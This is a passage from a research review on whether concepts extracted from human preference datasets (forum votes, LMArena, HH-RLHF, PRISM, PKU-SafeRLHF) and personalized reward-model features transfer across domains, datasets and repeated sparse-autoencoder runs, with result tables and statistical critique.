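The human results behind the average vary a lot by domain, as the table shows. The first three columns of figures use Gemini's direct comparisons, and the last gives the retained share using the 1–7 scores instead.

| Domain | In domain | Out of domain | Retained share | Retained share, 1–7 scores |
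|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 63.9% | 64.6% | 105% | 101% |
| Software | 70.8% | 66.8% | 81% | 108% |
| Legal | 62.3% | 61.0% | 89% | 79% |
| Food | 61.2% | 59.1% | 81% | 66% |
| Travel | 66.1% | 63.4% | 83% | 84% |
| Picks | 67.1% | 60.4% | 61% | 83% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.6% | 67.9% | 83% | 90% |
| PKU | 61.0% | 60.5% | 95% | 33% |
| Mean | 65.5% | 62.9% | 83% | 83% |

The two versions agree on the mean but differ widely on single domains. With 400 test pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is large for a dataset like PKU, where the concepts beat chance by only 11 points in domain. The mean of 83% is therefore much more reliable than any other row.

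The retained share also depends on how good the in-domain model is. Each domain had only about 350 training pairs for fitting weights on 75 shared concepts and, on average, about 92 specific ones. With thousands of pairs per domain, the adjustments would probably be more accurate and in-domain predictions better, so the same shared weights would retain a smaller share.

### What the test held out

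According to the appendix, Calderon and colleagues extracted their 624 concepts once, from all eight domains, and for the out-of-domain test they left a domain out only when they fitted the weights. If Gemini found a concept in food and three other domains, for example, the concept counts as shared and can have a weight in b, but without the food pairs it would have missed the threshold of four domains. The team used separate pairs for extraction, so the list didn't depend on any test pair. But it still drew on the held-out domain, so the 83% measures how well the weights transfer and leaves the transfer of the list untested.

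In another respect the test was harder than the view requires, because the view allows weights to change between settings and the team applied b to the new domain without refitting it. A developer with a few hundred new labels could refit the 75 shared weights and might recover part of the loss. But a list extracted without the new domain might perform worse. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

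So many concepts may have been shared partly because Gemini kept proposing the same general ones, such as "helpfulness", in batch after batch. The team collected ten of these and, in half the batches, instructed Gemini to propose something different. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced the human labels with the choices of a smaller Gemini model and got mostly the same concepts. They suspect that which response won has little effect on the concepts Gemini proposes. If so, finding "clarity" in four domains partly reflects Gemini's vocabulary, and only the fitted weights can show whether raters in those domains care about clarity.

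Even the weights may partly reflect which responses Gemini prefers overall. A judge that prefers a response may rate it higher on clarity, expertise and helpfulness alike. When asked directly which response was better, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 64.0% of the human labels, slightly more than the 62.9% that the transferred weights matched using Gemini's own concept ratings. A simple count of the concepts that favour each response might do nearly as well as the fitted weights. If it did, the result would be better evidence that Gemini recognizes good answers than that concept weights transfer. All three regressions that the team compared with its own fit their weights to the labels, so they cannot show whether a simple count would do as well.

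The choice of domains limits the result further. Six of the eight take their labels from forum votes. The team kept a pair only if the winner had at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, appeared later in the thread, and was of similar length. These rules sensibly remove the advantages of being early and being long. But people wrote these responses for a forum, and whenever the team held out one forum domain, the training data still included the other five.

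Excluding UltraFeedback makes little difference to the average retained share, which is 84% for the remaining seven domains. PKU matters more because it is the only domain made up of human comparisons of chatbot answers, the kind of data developers usually train reward models on. Its retained share is 95% with one kind of reading and 33% with the other. The evidence for transfer from forum voters to a chatbot developer's raters therefore comes from 400 pairs, and the results conflict.

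### Important concepts that few domains need

Calderon and colleagues conclude that many of the most important concepts are specific to a domain. For example, "concealment" matters a lot in PKU's safety data but hardly at all for recipes. The ten most important concepts for human choices include "recipe modification" in food and "avoiding self-promotion" in legal advice.

This seems to conflict with a loss of only 2.6 percentage points when the model ignores all such concepts. The way the team measures importance helps to reconcile the two. A concept's importance is approximately

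50 × (b_j + s_j(d))

where j labels the concept. This is the expected percentage increase in a response's predicted chance of winning when its reading on the concept rises by one unit. The formula doesn't include how often the concept is relevant. If advice on modifying a recipe decides one food question in fifty, the concept can rank near the top and still change very few predictions.

Another likely reason is that concepts are correlated. In a legal answer, self-promotion probably goes together with less authority and less useful advice. When the model cannot use "avoiding self-promotion", the shared weights on those other concepts can still predict most of the same choices, but an explanation based on those concepts would lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

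The division between shared and specific concepts also depends on the penalties. When the team raised λ_b sixteenfold, the number of non-zero shared weights for human preferences fell from 52 to 6, while the average number of specific weights per domain rose from 23 to 29. They report that the leading concepts stayed roughly the same. For their analysis of importance, they deliberately chose penalties that put more emphasis on domain-specific effects. Because the number of shared concepts changes with the penalties, it is weaker evidence for the view than out-of-domain accuracy.

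### Learning a common basis from many raters

Two groups studied personalized reward models, which predict one user's choices instead of an average person's. Their methods assume something very close to this view. They learn a set of features from some raters, freeze it, and fit only the weights for each new rater. The new raters don't contribute to the features, so these experiments avoid the main weakness of the eight-domain test.

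Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the reward for person i as

r_i(p, A) = w_i · R(p, A)

R turns a prompt and response into a short list of scores, called the reward basis, and w_i contains that person's weights. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so if some people like jokes and others dislike them, the basis needs one score that rises with jokes and another that falls. To compute R, the method applies a linear transformation to an existing reward model's internal vector. Training adjusts the transformation and all the training raters' weights together. For a new rater, the method keeps R fixed and chooses the weights that best fit a few labelled pairs.

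The table compares LoRe with a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices. All figures are accuracies on raters who took no part in training the basis.

| Data | New raters | Labels per new rater | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 paid workers | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

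On PRISM, LoRe was 71.0% accurate both for new raters and for those whose preferences had helped train the basis. On the summaries, it was 66.7% accurate for new workers and 66.2% for the original ones. The basis apparently transfers to new people with no loss of accuracy.

The simulated users are weaker evidence because Bose and colleagues created each one as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which guaranteed a common basis. This experiment shows that LoRe can recover such a basis, but not whether real people have one. The two experiments with real raters avoid this problem, but in both the team split a single pool at random. The new PRISM participants had answered the same recruitment call, used the same slider and chatted with the same 21 models as the training participants. These experiments therefore test transfer to new individuals but not to a new rater pool, which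 might differ in ways the basis was never fitted to represent.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, independently proposed almost the same model, without the restriction on the weights. For a new rater, fitting the weights is an ordinary logistic regression. In their main experiments they simulated raters who each like or dislike 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and the share of its words that also occur in the prompt. The model never saw these properties and had to learn its own features from the choices of 60 raters. For 500 new raters, its accuracy with 32 learned features grew with the number of labels each of them supplied:

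| Labels per new rater | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 79.0% |

Refitting weights therefore takes some data, but not much. LoRe's gain of ten points on PRISM from about four labels per person seems surprisingly large compared with these figures. But the settings differ, and PRISM participants may be easier to tell apart than raters with 13 independent tastes.

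Barreto and colleagues also tried learning the features from pooled choices, without identifying which rater made each one. With ten labels per new rater, refitting the weights on these features did no better than not adapting at all. This is because opposing preferences cancel out when pooled. If half the raters like jokes and half dislike them, jokes don't help predict the pooled label, so the network is unlikely to learn a feature for them. Refitting the weights then can't capture a new rater's preference about jokes. This problem affects methods that extract concepts from pooled choices, and most preference datasets are published as one pool. An SAE trained only on texts, like that of Movva and colleagues, avoids this problem because its features don't depend on labels.

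The number of raters matters as well as the number of labels. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its error on new raters drawn from the same population. If m raters each label n pairs, then for large m the bound is approximately

√( 2g · (V_within / n + V_between) / m )

V_within measures how much the error varies between one rater's pairs, V_between measures how much the average error varies from rater to rater, and g depends only on the confidence required. Collecting more labels per rater shrinks the V_within term but doesn't change V_between / m. A dataset like HH-RLHF, where about 20 workers supplied most of the labels at one stage, could therefore grow tenfold with labels from the same workers without giving a much better guarantee for a new worker.

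The bound assumes that new raters come from the same population as the old ones. One simulation broke this assumption by changing how often the training raters liked each property, while keeping the new raters' tastes fixed. Accuracy fell much less for the adaptive model than for an ordinary pooled one. The properties that mattered stayed the same and only their popularity changed, which is the situation the view describes.

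In a less artificial test, Barreto and colleagues treated existing reward models as raters, using eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They learned features from the choices of all but one model, then used 50 labelled pairs to fit weights for the one left out. The learned features matched or clearly beat a pooled model in most cases, which suggests that reward models trained by different groups share features to some extent. But the team used only pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, because the models otherwise agreed too much for adaptation to help.

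### Shared features may not be readable concepts

Neither method produces a list of concepts that a developer could read. LoRe's basis scores have no names, and nothing in its training encourages each score to follow a single property. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each of their features can be read as a criterion people use, but good predictions do not guarantee this.

Suppose a model has learned one feature for brevity, u, and one for humour, v, and a rater gives them weights of 3 and 1. Now replace them with the features u + v and u − v, and change the weights to 2 and 1. The score is unchanged for every response:

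3u + v = 2(u + v) + 1(u − v)

The same substitution works for every rater, so no amount of preference data could determine which pair of features Barreto and colleagues' model should learn. Responses at one end of u + v would be short jokes, and those at the other would be long, serious answers. An LLM asked to describe this feature might call it "wit", and a developer looking for the effect of brevity alone would not find it on the list.

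## The view that concepts belong to the dataset they came from

The evidence also supports a second view, that a list of concepts describes one dataset, with its particular prompts, responses and raters, and that an analyst should extract a new list for each new dataset. Both views allow the concepts' weights to change between settings. The second view adds that the list itself changes, or that the weights change so unpredictably that reusing the old list saves little work.

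Some of the concepts that Movva and colleagues found seem specific to one dataset. On HH-RLHF, responses that mentioned children gained 8 percentage points at equal length, and responses that avoided references to robots, aliens or being human gained 10. These concepts probably reflect what the crowdworkers happened to ask Anthropic's early models and how those models answered, rather than any particular interest in children or aliens. In the preference data for Tulu 3, an open family of language models, responses with a JSON code block gained 22 points, presumably because some prompts asked for JSON.

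Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues make a more radical argument, about the raters, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, built preferences on the spot from cues in the context, or understood the same question differently, and they argue that these problems are common in judgments about values. If a rater forms a view on jokes only when a particular pair appears in a particular interface, the rater has no general liking for jokes that could carry over to another dataset. This can't be true of all preferences, since what LoRe learned from some PRISM participants helped to predict the choices of others. But both groups used the same interface and chatbots, so the contextual cues were also the same.

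### Twelve concepts in five datasets

Movva and colleagues tested whether preferences for the same concept differ between datasets. Because each dataset had its own SAE, they chose twelve concepts that they found interesting and general enough to occur in several datasets. GPT-5-mini then compared the responses in 10,000 random pairs from each of LMArena, Reddit, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, and judged which response showed each concept more. The team used these judgments to calculate each concept's effect on win rate, holding length constant.

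Several effects changed sign between datasets. A flippant joke in place of advice helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, while PRISM's raters disliked that tone, and their dislike was the largest effect of all. A critical stance that stresses harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit and hurt on Community Alignment.

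The datasets tended to divide the same way each time, with Reddit and LMArena on one side and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Reddit and LMArena get their labels from visitors to a public website, while the other three projects recruited their raters. Reddit and LMArena are otherwise very different, since people write the responses on Reddit and chatbots write them on LMArena. The reversals may therefore have something to do with who rates and why, but five datasets are too few to establish this, and their prompts also differ.

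A change in an effect's sign is better evidence of a real difference than a change in its size, because random errors by the judge usually shrink an effect towards zero and would not normally turn a liking into a dislike.

### Refusals, and the trouble with matching descriptions

The most serious conflict concerns safety. Refusals carried a 31-point penalty in LMArena, but in HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who applied LMArena's weight to HH-RLHF would tend to predict the wrong winner in the pairs where a mistake matters most. Similarly, responses lost 34 points for fulfilling a harmful request in PKU-SafeRLHF but gained 10 points for fulfilling a request that violates content guidelines in the Tulu data.

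These four figures come from the datasets' own SAEs, not the common judge, so they compare concepts whose descriptions are only similar. The LMArena concept covers refusals of any request, while the HH-RLHF concept covers only violent and illegal requests. A broader HH-RLHF concept, for apologies, refusals or pleasantries in place of an answer, had an effect of −3 points, so the raters did not favour refusals in general. In one part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic also told workers to mark the more harmful reply, so the penalty for engaging partly reflects those instructions.

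Similar descriptions can be misleading even within one dataset. The table pairs concepts that come from the same SAE.

| Dataset | Concept | Effect | Similar concept | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | Detailed response of several sentences, with explanations | −10 |
| PRISM | Neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions | +5 | Neutral, informational tone without personal opinions | −8 |
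| LMArena | Direct and focused on content, without pleasantries | +5 | Direct and focused on the task, without small talk | −6 |

Some of the smaller effects may be noise, but the two Reddit effects are large. The same voters are unlikely to both like and dislike detailed explanations, so at least one description probably misses what activates its feature. If an analyst had found one of these concepts on Reddit and the other in a second dataset, the difference would have looked like a disagreement between rater pools. The comparison with a common judge is therefore stronger evidence than any comparison of concept lists.

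Even so, the conflict over refusals is probably real, because LMArena visitors nearly always voted against refusals of toxic requests in the pairs where the feature was strongest.

### Preferences that held across datasets

Movva and colleagues found consistent preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting over paragraphs of prose. On Community Alignment, directness added 36 points and writing in prose instead of lists subtracted 48. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold text added 19 points. Findeis and colleagues similarly found that numbered lists helped in all three of the datasets they compared.

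The preference for structure has exceptions. On LMArena, a concept for responses without lists or multiple options gained 6 points, and on PRISM, a concept for a single high-level response without lists gained 5. These gains may come from prompts that call for one answer, such as a request for a poem. If so, the preference for structure is an average over the prompts people usually write, and it could shrink or disappear in a dataset with different prompts.

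The two concepts that stayed constant, "answers the question" and "is well organized", are also very general. A developer could have listed them without extracting anything, so their stability is weak evidence that more specific concepts transfer.

### What happens when developers mix datasets

Developers often pool several preference datasets to train one model. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in such a mixture may cancel out or influence the model in unexpected ways.

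Opposite preferences can cancel out when raters are pooled, as happened in the work of Barreto and colleagues. Suppose one dataset's raters have a weight of 0.5 on jokes and another's have a weight of −0.5. If two responses differ only in that one scores a unit higher on jokes, that response wins 62% of the time in the first dataset and 38% in the second. In an equal mixture it wins 50% of the time, so a regression with a single joke weight estimates that weight as zero. If three quarters of the pairs come from the first dataset, it wins 56% of the time and the fitted weight is about 0.25, which matches neither group's weight.

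*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' feedback but is missing from the training data, such as which group a rater belongs to. It proves that standard preference learning combines preferences from different hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others on average.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies about flat bread in the order joke, list, essay, and the other 40% rank them list, essay, joke. The joke beats each of the other replies 60% of the time. The list beats the joke 40% of the time and the essay every time, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison will therefore score the list highest, even though most raters prefer the joke. If the developer removed the essay from the data, the joke would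 score highest, although no rater had changed their ranking. Whether a dataset appears to favor jokes can therefore depend on which other responses it contains.

These examples assume that the model can't distinguish the groups. That is true of a regression on concept differences, but a reward model also takes the prompt as input. If the two datasets have different kinds of prompts, it can learn to reward jokes on forum questions and penalize them elsewhere. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found that the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF share less than 1% of their prompts and contain no pairs with flipped labels. The two parts conflict because their prompts and criteria differ, and a large enough model could in principle fit both. Opposite concept weights suggest that a reward model trained on the mixture may lose one of the preferences, but they don't prove that it will.

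Giving groups of raters separate prompts causes another problem, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats as confounding. If the raters who care about helpfulness see only everyday prompts, the data cannot show how they would have judged responses to dangerous ones. The reward model still scores those responses, but only by extrapolating from the raters' preferences on everyday prompts.

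Researchers have proposed alternatives to plain pooling. *Distributional Preference Learning* has the model estimate a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range can indicate disagreement. In its experiments, this method detected hidden context in chatbot training data and made the resulting chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) instead weights the training examples to suit a target, such as expert preferences, though the developer still has to decide whose preferences to target. One of its experimental mixtures combines 45,000 human-labeled LMArena pairs with 110,000 labeled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

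### How far the reversals support the view

Sign reversals are compatible with the view that only weights change. GPT-5-mini could find an effect of jokes on both Reddit and HH-RLHF only because both datasets contain jokes and the same description identifies them in both. In a reversal, then, the concept's weight fails to transfer, even though the concept seems to vary and be detectable in both datasets.

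The judge may have given one name to different things. A joke that wins votes on Reddit was good enough for a person to post, whereas a joke in HH-RLHF comes from an early language model and may be a clumsy way to avoid the question. Reddit's SAE has separate features for a joke or one-liner, which gained 3 points, and for a curt, dismissive quip, which lost 3, though both effects are small. GPT-5-mini might well count both as flippant jokes. If Reddit has more of the first kind and HH-RLHF more of the second, the sign could change even if both groups of raters had the same sense of humour. Splitting the concept into finer ones and having people check the judge's readings in each dataset would help settle this.

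The comparison also gives no estimate of how often transfer fails. Movva and colleagues chose concepts for their generality, which excludes most concepts found in only one dataset. They also chose concepts that seemed interesting, which may have favoured those whose effects reverse between datasets. They then dropped every combination of concept and dataset in which the concept occurred in fewer than 5% of pairs. This is sensible for measuring effects, because rare concepts give noisy estimates, but it removes the cases where variation fails to transfer.

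The same rule would exclude some important concepts even in their own dataset. On PRISM, responses lost 32 points for answering only "yes" and 18 for lacking substantive information about Israel and Palestine, but these features were active in just 3% and 2% of pairs.

Movva and colleagues conclude that most preferences are dataset-specific, but they support this with examples, mainly from PRISM, rather than a count. Their published lists of concepts give mixed evidence. Many of Community Alignment's concepts concern topics, such as technology, food or outdoor activities, that hardly appear in the other lists. Yet separately trained SAEs produced a concept about asking clarifying or follow-up questions in five of the seven datasets, and one about refusing to answer also in five. To measure the overlap, a judge would have to apply every concept on every list to all the other datasets and record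 where the paired responses differ.

An analyst who applies one vocabulary to several datasets is likely to find more similarity between them. *Value Imprint* describes a classifier that sorted the contents of three RLHF datasets by a single set of human values. Values related to knowledge and information seeking dominated all three, while well-being, justice, and human and animal rights were among the rarest. But the classifier measured which values appear, and a value can be equally common in two datasets even if raters favor it in one and reject it in the other.

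### Few concepts need not be the same concepts

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of WIMHF that Movva and Pierson presented as a workshop poster in 2025, reports that across six datasets, just 5–10 concepts account for much of the preference signal that full embeddings can predict. This result might seem to favour a shared list of concepts.

This result concerns the number of concepts needed within each dataset. The total across all six datasets would be 5–10 if they need the same concepts and 30–60 if they have none in common. The result is consistent with either total, so it isn't evidence for one view over the other.

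Comparing the lists could understate or overstate how much the datasets share, because the method selects concepts that predict choices and many concepts occur together. It might select "uses a list" in one dataset and "gives several concrete suggestions" in another, even if raters in both simply like thorough answers. Conversely, "answers directly" could appear on two lists but mean mostly "does not refuse" on LMArena and "does not reply with a question" on HH-RLHF.

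Full embeddings are also a low standard for some datasets. On HH-RLHF, they predict choices much worse than a reward model, so a short list of concepts could capture most of the embeddings' signal and still miss much of what predicts the raters' choices.

In the later version, the number of concepts that significantly predict choices ranges from 7 on LMArena and PKU-SafeRLHF to 29 on Community Alignment. Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets, and with more pairs even weak effects become significant, so the higher count does not mean that its raters have more preferences. These counts are consistent with the earlier claim because a concept can be statistically significant and add very little to prediction.

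*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports a similarly short list for a single dataset. Its method produced nearly 5,000 preferences from individual choices, then merged and refined them into 21 preferences and 21 topics that cover more than 89% of the data. Merging so many preferences makes the concepts broad, and broad concepts will apply to many pairs in almost any dataset. High coverage on another dataset would therefore be unsurprising, and it would not show whether that dataset's raters had the same likes and dislikes.

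## Whether repeated extraction finds the same concepts

Running the same extraction twice on one dataset would give somewhat different lists of concepts, because an SAE starts training from random numbers and an LLM may describe the same feature differently each time. This variation affects comparisons between datasets. Suppose an analyst extracts 20 concepts from Reddit and 20 from HH-RLHF, and only eight appear on both lists. That small overlap would be good evidence of a real difference between the datasets if two runs on Reddit shared 19 concepts, but very little evidence if they shared only nine.

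### A second seed and a second embedding model

Movva and colleagues trained two SAEs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds, which set an SAE's starting values. They matched each feature in one run to the feature in the other run whose description had the most similar embedding. They report that a randomly chosen feature generally has a close counterpart, and they print five example pairs, including one in which both descriptions are about refusing to provide harmful or offensive content. They also repeated the whole procedure on HH-RLHF with ModernBERT, an open-weight embedding model, in place of OpenAI's model. They print five pairs from that comparison too and call them very similar.

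Some of the ten pairs match less closely than others. For example, one feature from the OpenAI run describes responses that give no instructions for a harmful or rude action. Its ModernBERT match describes brief responses without specific information, and doesn't mention harm.

We can't tell from the examples what share of features recurs. Movva and colleagues give no match rate, and no baseline for how similar the nearest descriptions would be by chance. A baseline matters because every feature has a nearest match, however poor, and descriptions from one dataset tend to resemble each other. For example, six of the 24 concepts on the published HH-RLHF list mention clarification or clarifying questions, so a new feature about clarification would have a close match on that list even if the two were active on quite different pairs.

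Several features can also share the same nearest match. Studies of SAE stability often pair features one to one and count a pair only if its similarity exceeds a threshold, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does with a threshold of 0.7. A natural baseline for WIMHF would match the HH-RLHF descriptions to those from another dataset, such as PRISM. If two HH-RLHF runs matched each other no better than HH-RLHF matched PRISM, the match would reflect only the general vocabulary of feature descriptions.

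The printed pairs make it plausible that the main themes of HH-RLHF, such as refusing, deflecting and asking for clarification, appear in each run, but they are weak evidence about whether individual features do. Movva and colleagues report no such check for the other six datasets.

### Dictionary size and fidelity

The size of an SAE's dictionary, which is its set of features, greatly changes the list of concepts. On Community Alignment, 128 features gave 72 distinct concepts and the standard size gave 24, so at least 48 of the 72 have no one-to-one counterpart on the shorter list, although some may be narrower versions of concepts on it. An analyst who used 32 features on one dataset and 128 on another would find dozens of "new" concepts just from the difference in dictionary size.

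Movva and colleagues avoid this problem by using 32 features for every dataset, but they note that a dataset with more varied prompts and responses may need a larger dictionary. A concept may be missing from such a dataset's list because the dataset contains more concepts than 32 features can cover.

The larger SAEs also contain more repeated features. Averaged over the seven datasets, the share of features that were both distinct and well described fell from 39.3% with 32 features to 29.2% with 128. (Another of the team's tables gives 18.0 of 32, or 56%, for the smaller size, and the team does not explain the difference.) Since the larger SAEs did not predict choices better, their extra features seem to add little that the smaller SAEs had not already captured in some form.

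The descriptions add their own uncertainty. The SAE helps, since an average of 19.6 of its features passed the fidelity test, compared with 12.7 of the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most. But an average fidelity of 0.33 means a description accounts for only about 11% of the variance in a feature's activation (0.33² ≈ 0.11). The 0.33 may also be slightly too high, because the team kept the best of five descriptions for each feature. If all five were equally good, picking the highest score on samples of 300 pairs could add about 0.06 by chance.

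Movva and colleagues point out that fidelity can be low because the feature has no clear meaning, the description is poor, or the LLM judge makes mistakes. If the description is at fault, a second run could learn the same feature but describe it differently, and the analyst would count one concept as two.

### Two methods on the same pairs

Changing the extraction method also changes which concepts are found. The table compares the top ten concepts from WIMHF with the top ten from Inverse Constitutional AI for each dataset. It shows how many concepts significantly predicted choices when each method's ten were in a separate regression and when all 20 were in a joint one.

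| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | Inverse Constitutional AI, separate | WIMHF, joint | Inverse Constitutional AI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

A concept is significant in the joint regression only if it helps predict choices after controlling for the other 19. Since 34 concepts from one method and 21 from the other remain significant, each method found something that the other's top ten missed. The balance varies by dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, half of WIMHF's eight significant concepts lose significance and all eight from Inverse Constitutional AI keep it, while on Community Alignment only one from Inverse Constitutional AI remains significant.

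WIMHF's full list for Community Alignment has 29 significant concepts, so its top-ten list had to omit at least 19.

Measurement error probably makes the two lists look more different than they are. Suppose both methods have a concept for refusals, but the SAE misses some refusals and the LLM that applies the principle misses others. Each measurement then corrects some of the other's mistakes, so both can be significant even though the concept is the same. The counts therefore show that neither set of measurements is complete, but not that the methods found different concepts. The lists themselves give more direct evidence of real omissions. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI found neither the preference for Markdown formatting on LMArena nor the dislike of luxury recommendations on Community Alignment.

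This comparison comes from the paper that introduced WIMHF, so an independent repetition would be useful, but the exact counts matter little here. If two methods can give such different lists for the same pairs, differences between a WIMHF list for one dataset and an Inverse Constitutional AI list for another are not evidence that the datasets differ.

### The dispute over canonical features

Most research on whether SAEs find the same features each time concerns language model activations, where dictionaries have thousands of features. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find canonical features, a unique and complete set that cannot be broken down further.

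*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random seed learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens of text in the same order. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that adds it to the reconstruction. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one, once with each kind of vector, and called a feature shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% were shared. When they compared nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Two larger SAEs, trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each and different seeds, shared 30%.

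Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an LLM given its description could predict quite accurately where it was active. So a clear description is poor evidence that a feature will recur. Three outside researchers read 47 of WIMHF's predictive concepts and found all of them interpretable, but this is also poor evidence that those concepts will recur.

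Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found much more agreement between SAEs of the same size. They report that 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of equal size, across eight sizes from 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small. Paulo and Belrose attribute such high figures to smaller dictionaries and to a different type of SAE, which penalizes activations instead of keeping only the strongest. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this type is more stable.

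Leask and colleagues found that SAEs of different sizes learned different features. An SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in an SAE with 768. Adding these unmatched features to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they contained information that it lacked. Larger SAEs also tended to merge simpler features. For example, one feature for Albert Einstein could be broken down into parts such as scientists, famous people and Germany. Preference concepts can also be compounds, such as "Makes a flippant joke instead of substantive advice", one of the twelve concepts Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. It combines the presence of a joke with the absence of substantive advice, so one run might learn the compound and another its two parts.

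Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they report a consistency of 0.80 between runs for SAEs that keep only the strongest activations, given suitable design choices. They also found that more consistent features had more similar verbal explanations. The 0.80 is an average correlation between matched features, which can be high even if a sizeable minority have no good match, so it doesn't directly contradict the 42%.

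Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer an explanation for the instability in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a language model builds its vectors from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few present in any text. Under this assumption, they prove that an SAE of limited size approximately recovers the atomic features most common in its training data, and that larger SAEs add rarer ones. They tested this on text embeddings, which WIMHF also uses. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

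If the theory holds for preference data, two datasets could draw on the same concepts and still give different lists. Suppose joking is the 20th most common difference between responses on Reddit and the 40th on HH-RLHF. An SAE with 32 features would probably list it only for Reddit, even though both datasets contain jokes. This supports the view that concepts are shared, but it also makes comparing short lists a poor test of that view. However, no SAE can separate two atoms that always occur together, so a dataset in which every thorough answer is a list would give one concept for both thoroughness and list formatting.

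Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similarities between the SAE features of different language models. They paired features that were active on the same words, dropped pairs that seemed meaningless or duplicated, and compared how the remaining features were arranged in each model. For middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. But they typically kept only about 20% of the pairs, and they acknowledge that many features are specific to one SAE. The matched features have similar relations to each other across models, but most features could still have no match.

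Repeated extraction may recover broad themes more reliably than individual features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across random seeds, while broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites a possible geometric explanation, which is that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of features. For example, features for brevity and humour could be replaced by their sum and difference.

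### From thousands of features to 32

These percentages don't apply directly to WIMHF. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between seeds with smaller dictionaries, fewer features active at once and longer training. WIMHF's 32 features, with about four active per pair, should therefore increase agreement. But its SAE is of the less stable type that keeps only the strongest activations, and a preference dataset has far less text than eight billion tokens. The smallest dictionaries that Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues describe have 768 and 512 features, at least 16 times as many as WIMHF's.

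Features extracted from a small model are not necessarily stable. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examined a medical model with 14.5 million parameters and found that 21% of features recurred across three seeds. It suggests that the model's small size and narrow vocabulary reduced agreement.

WIMHF's most common features probably recur more than 42% of the time, but this is a guess. Measuring it directly would take little compute, because the two matrices of a WIMHF autoencoder contain only about 100,000 numbers. An analyst could train twenty autoencoders on each dataset and count how many features recur.

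### One name, two detectors

That count would depend on what "the same feature" means. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, list several possible criteria, including the feature's direction, the inputs on which it is active and its verbal explanation. They prove that two features can have identical directions without ever being active on the same input, or always be active together despite having unrelated directions. They do not analyze verbal explanations, which are the only criterion used in WIMHF's robustness checks.

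When fidelity is low, two runs can produce features that have the same description but mostly respond to different pairs. Suppose two features share a description, and each correlates at 0.33 with an LLM judge's readings of that description on the same pairs. If the features have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.11. Without that assumption, it could be anything from −0.78 to 1.

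In PKU-SafeRLHF, two features of a single SAE have nearly the same description. One is described as fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing, and the other as fulfilling "a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing". The first is active in 27% of pairs and the second in 16%, so at least 11% of pairs activate the first but not the second. Their effects also differ, at −34 and −21 points.

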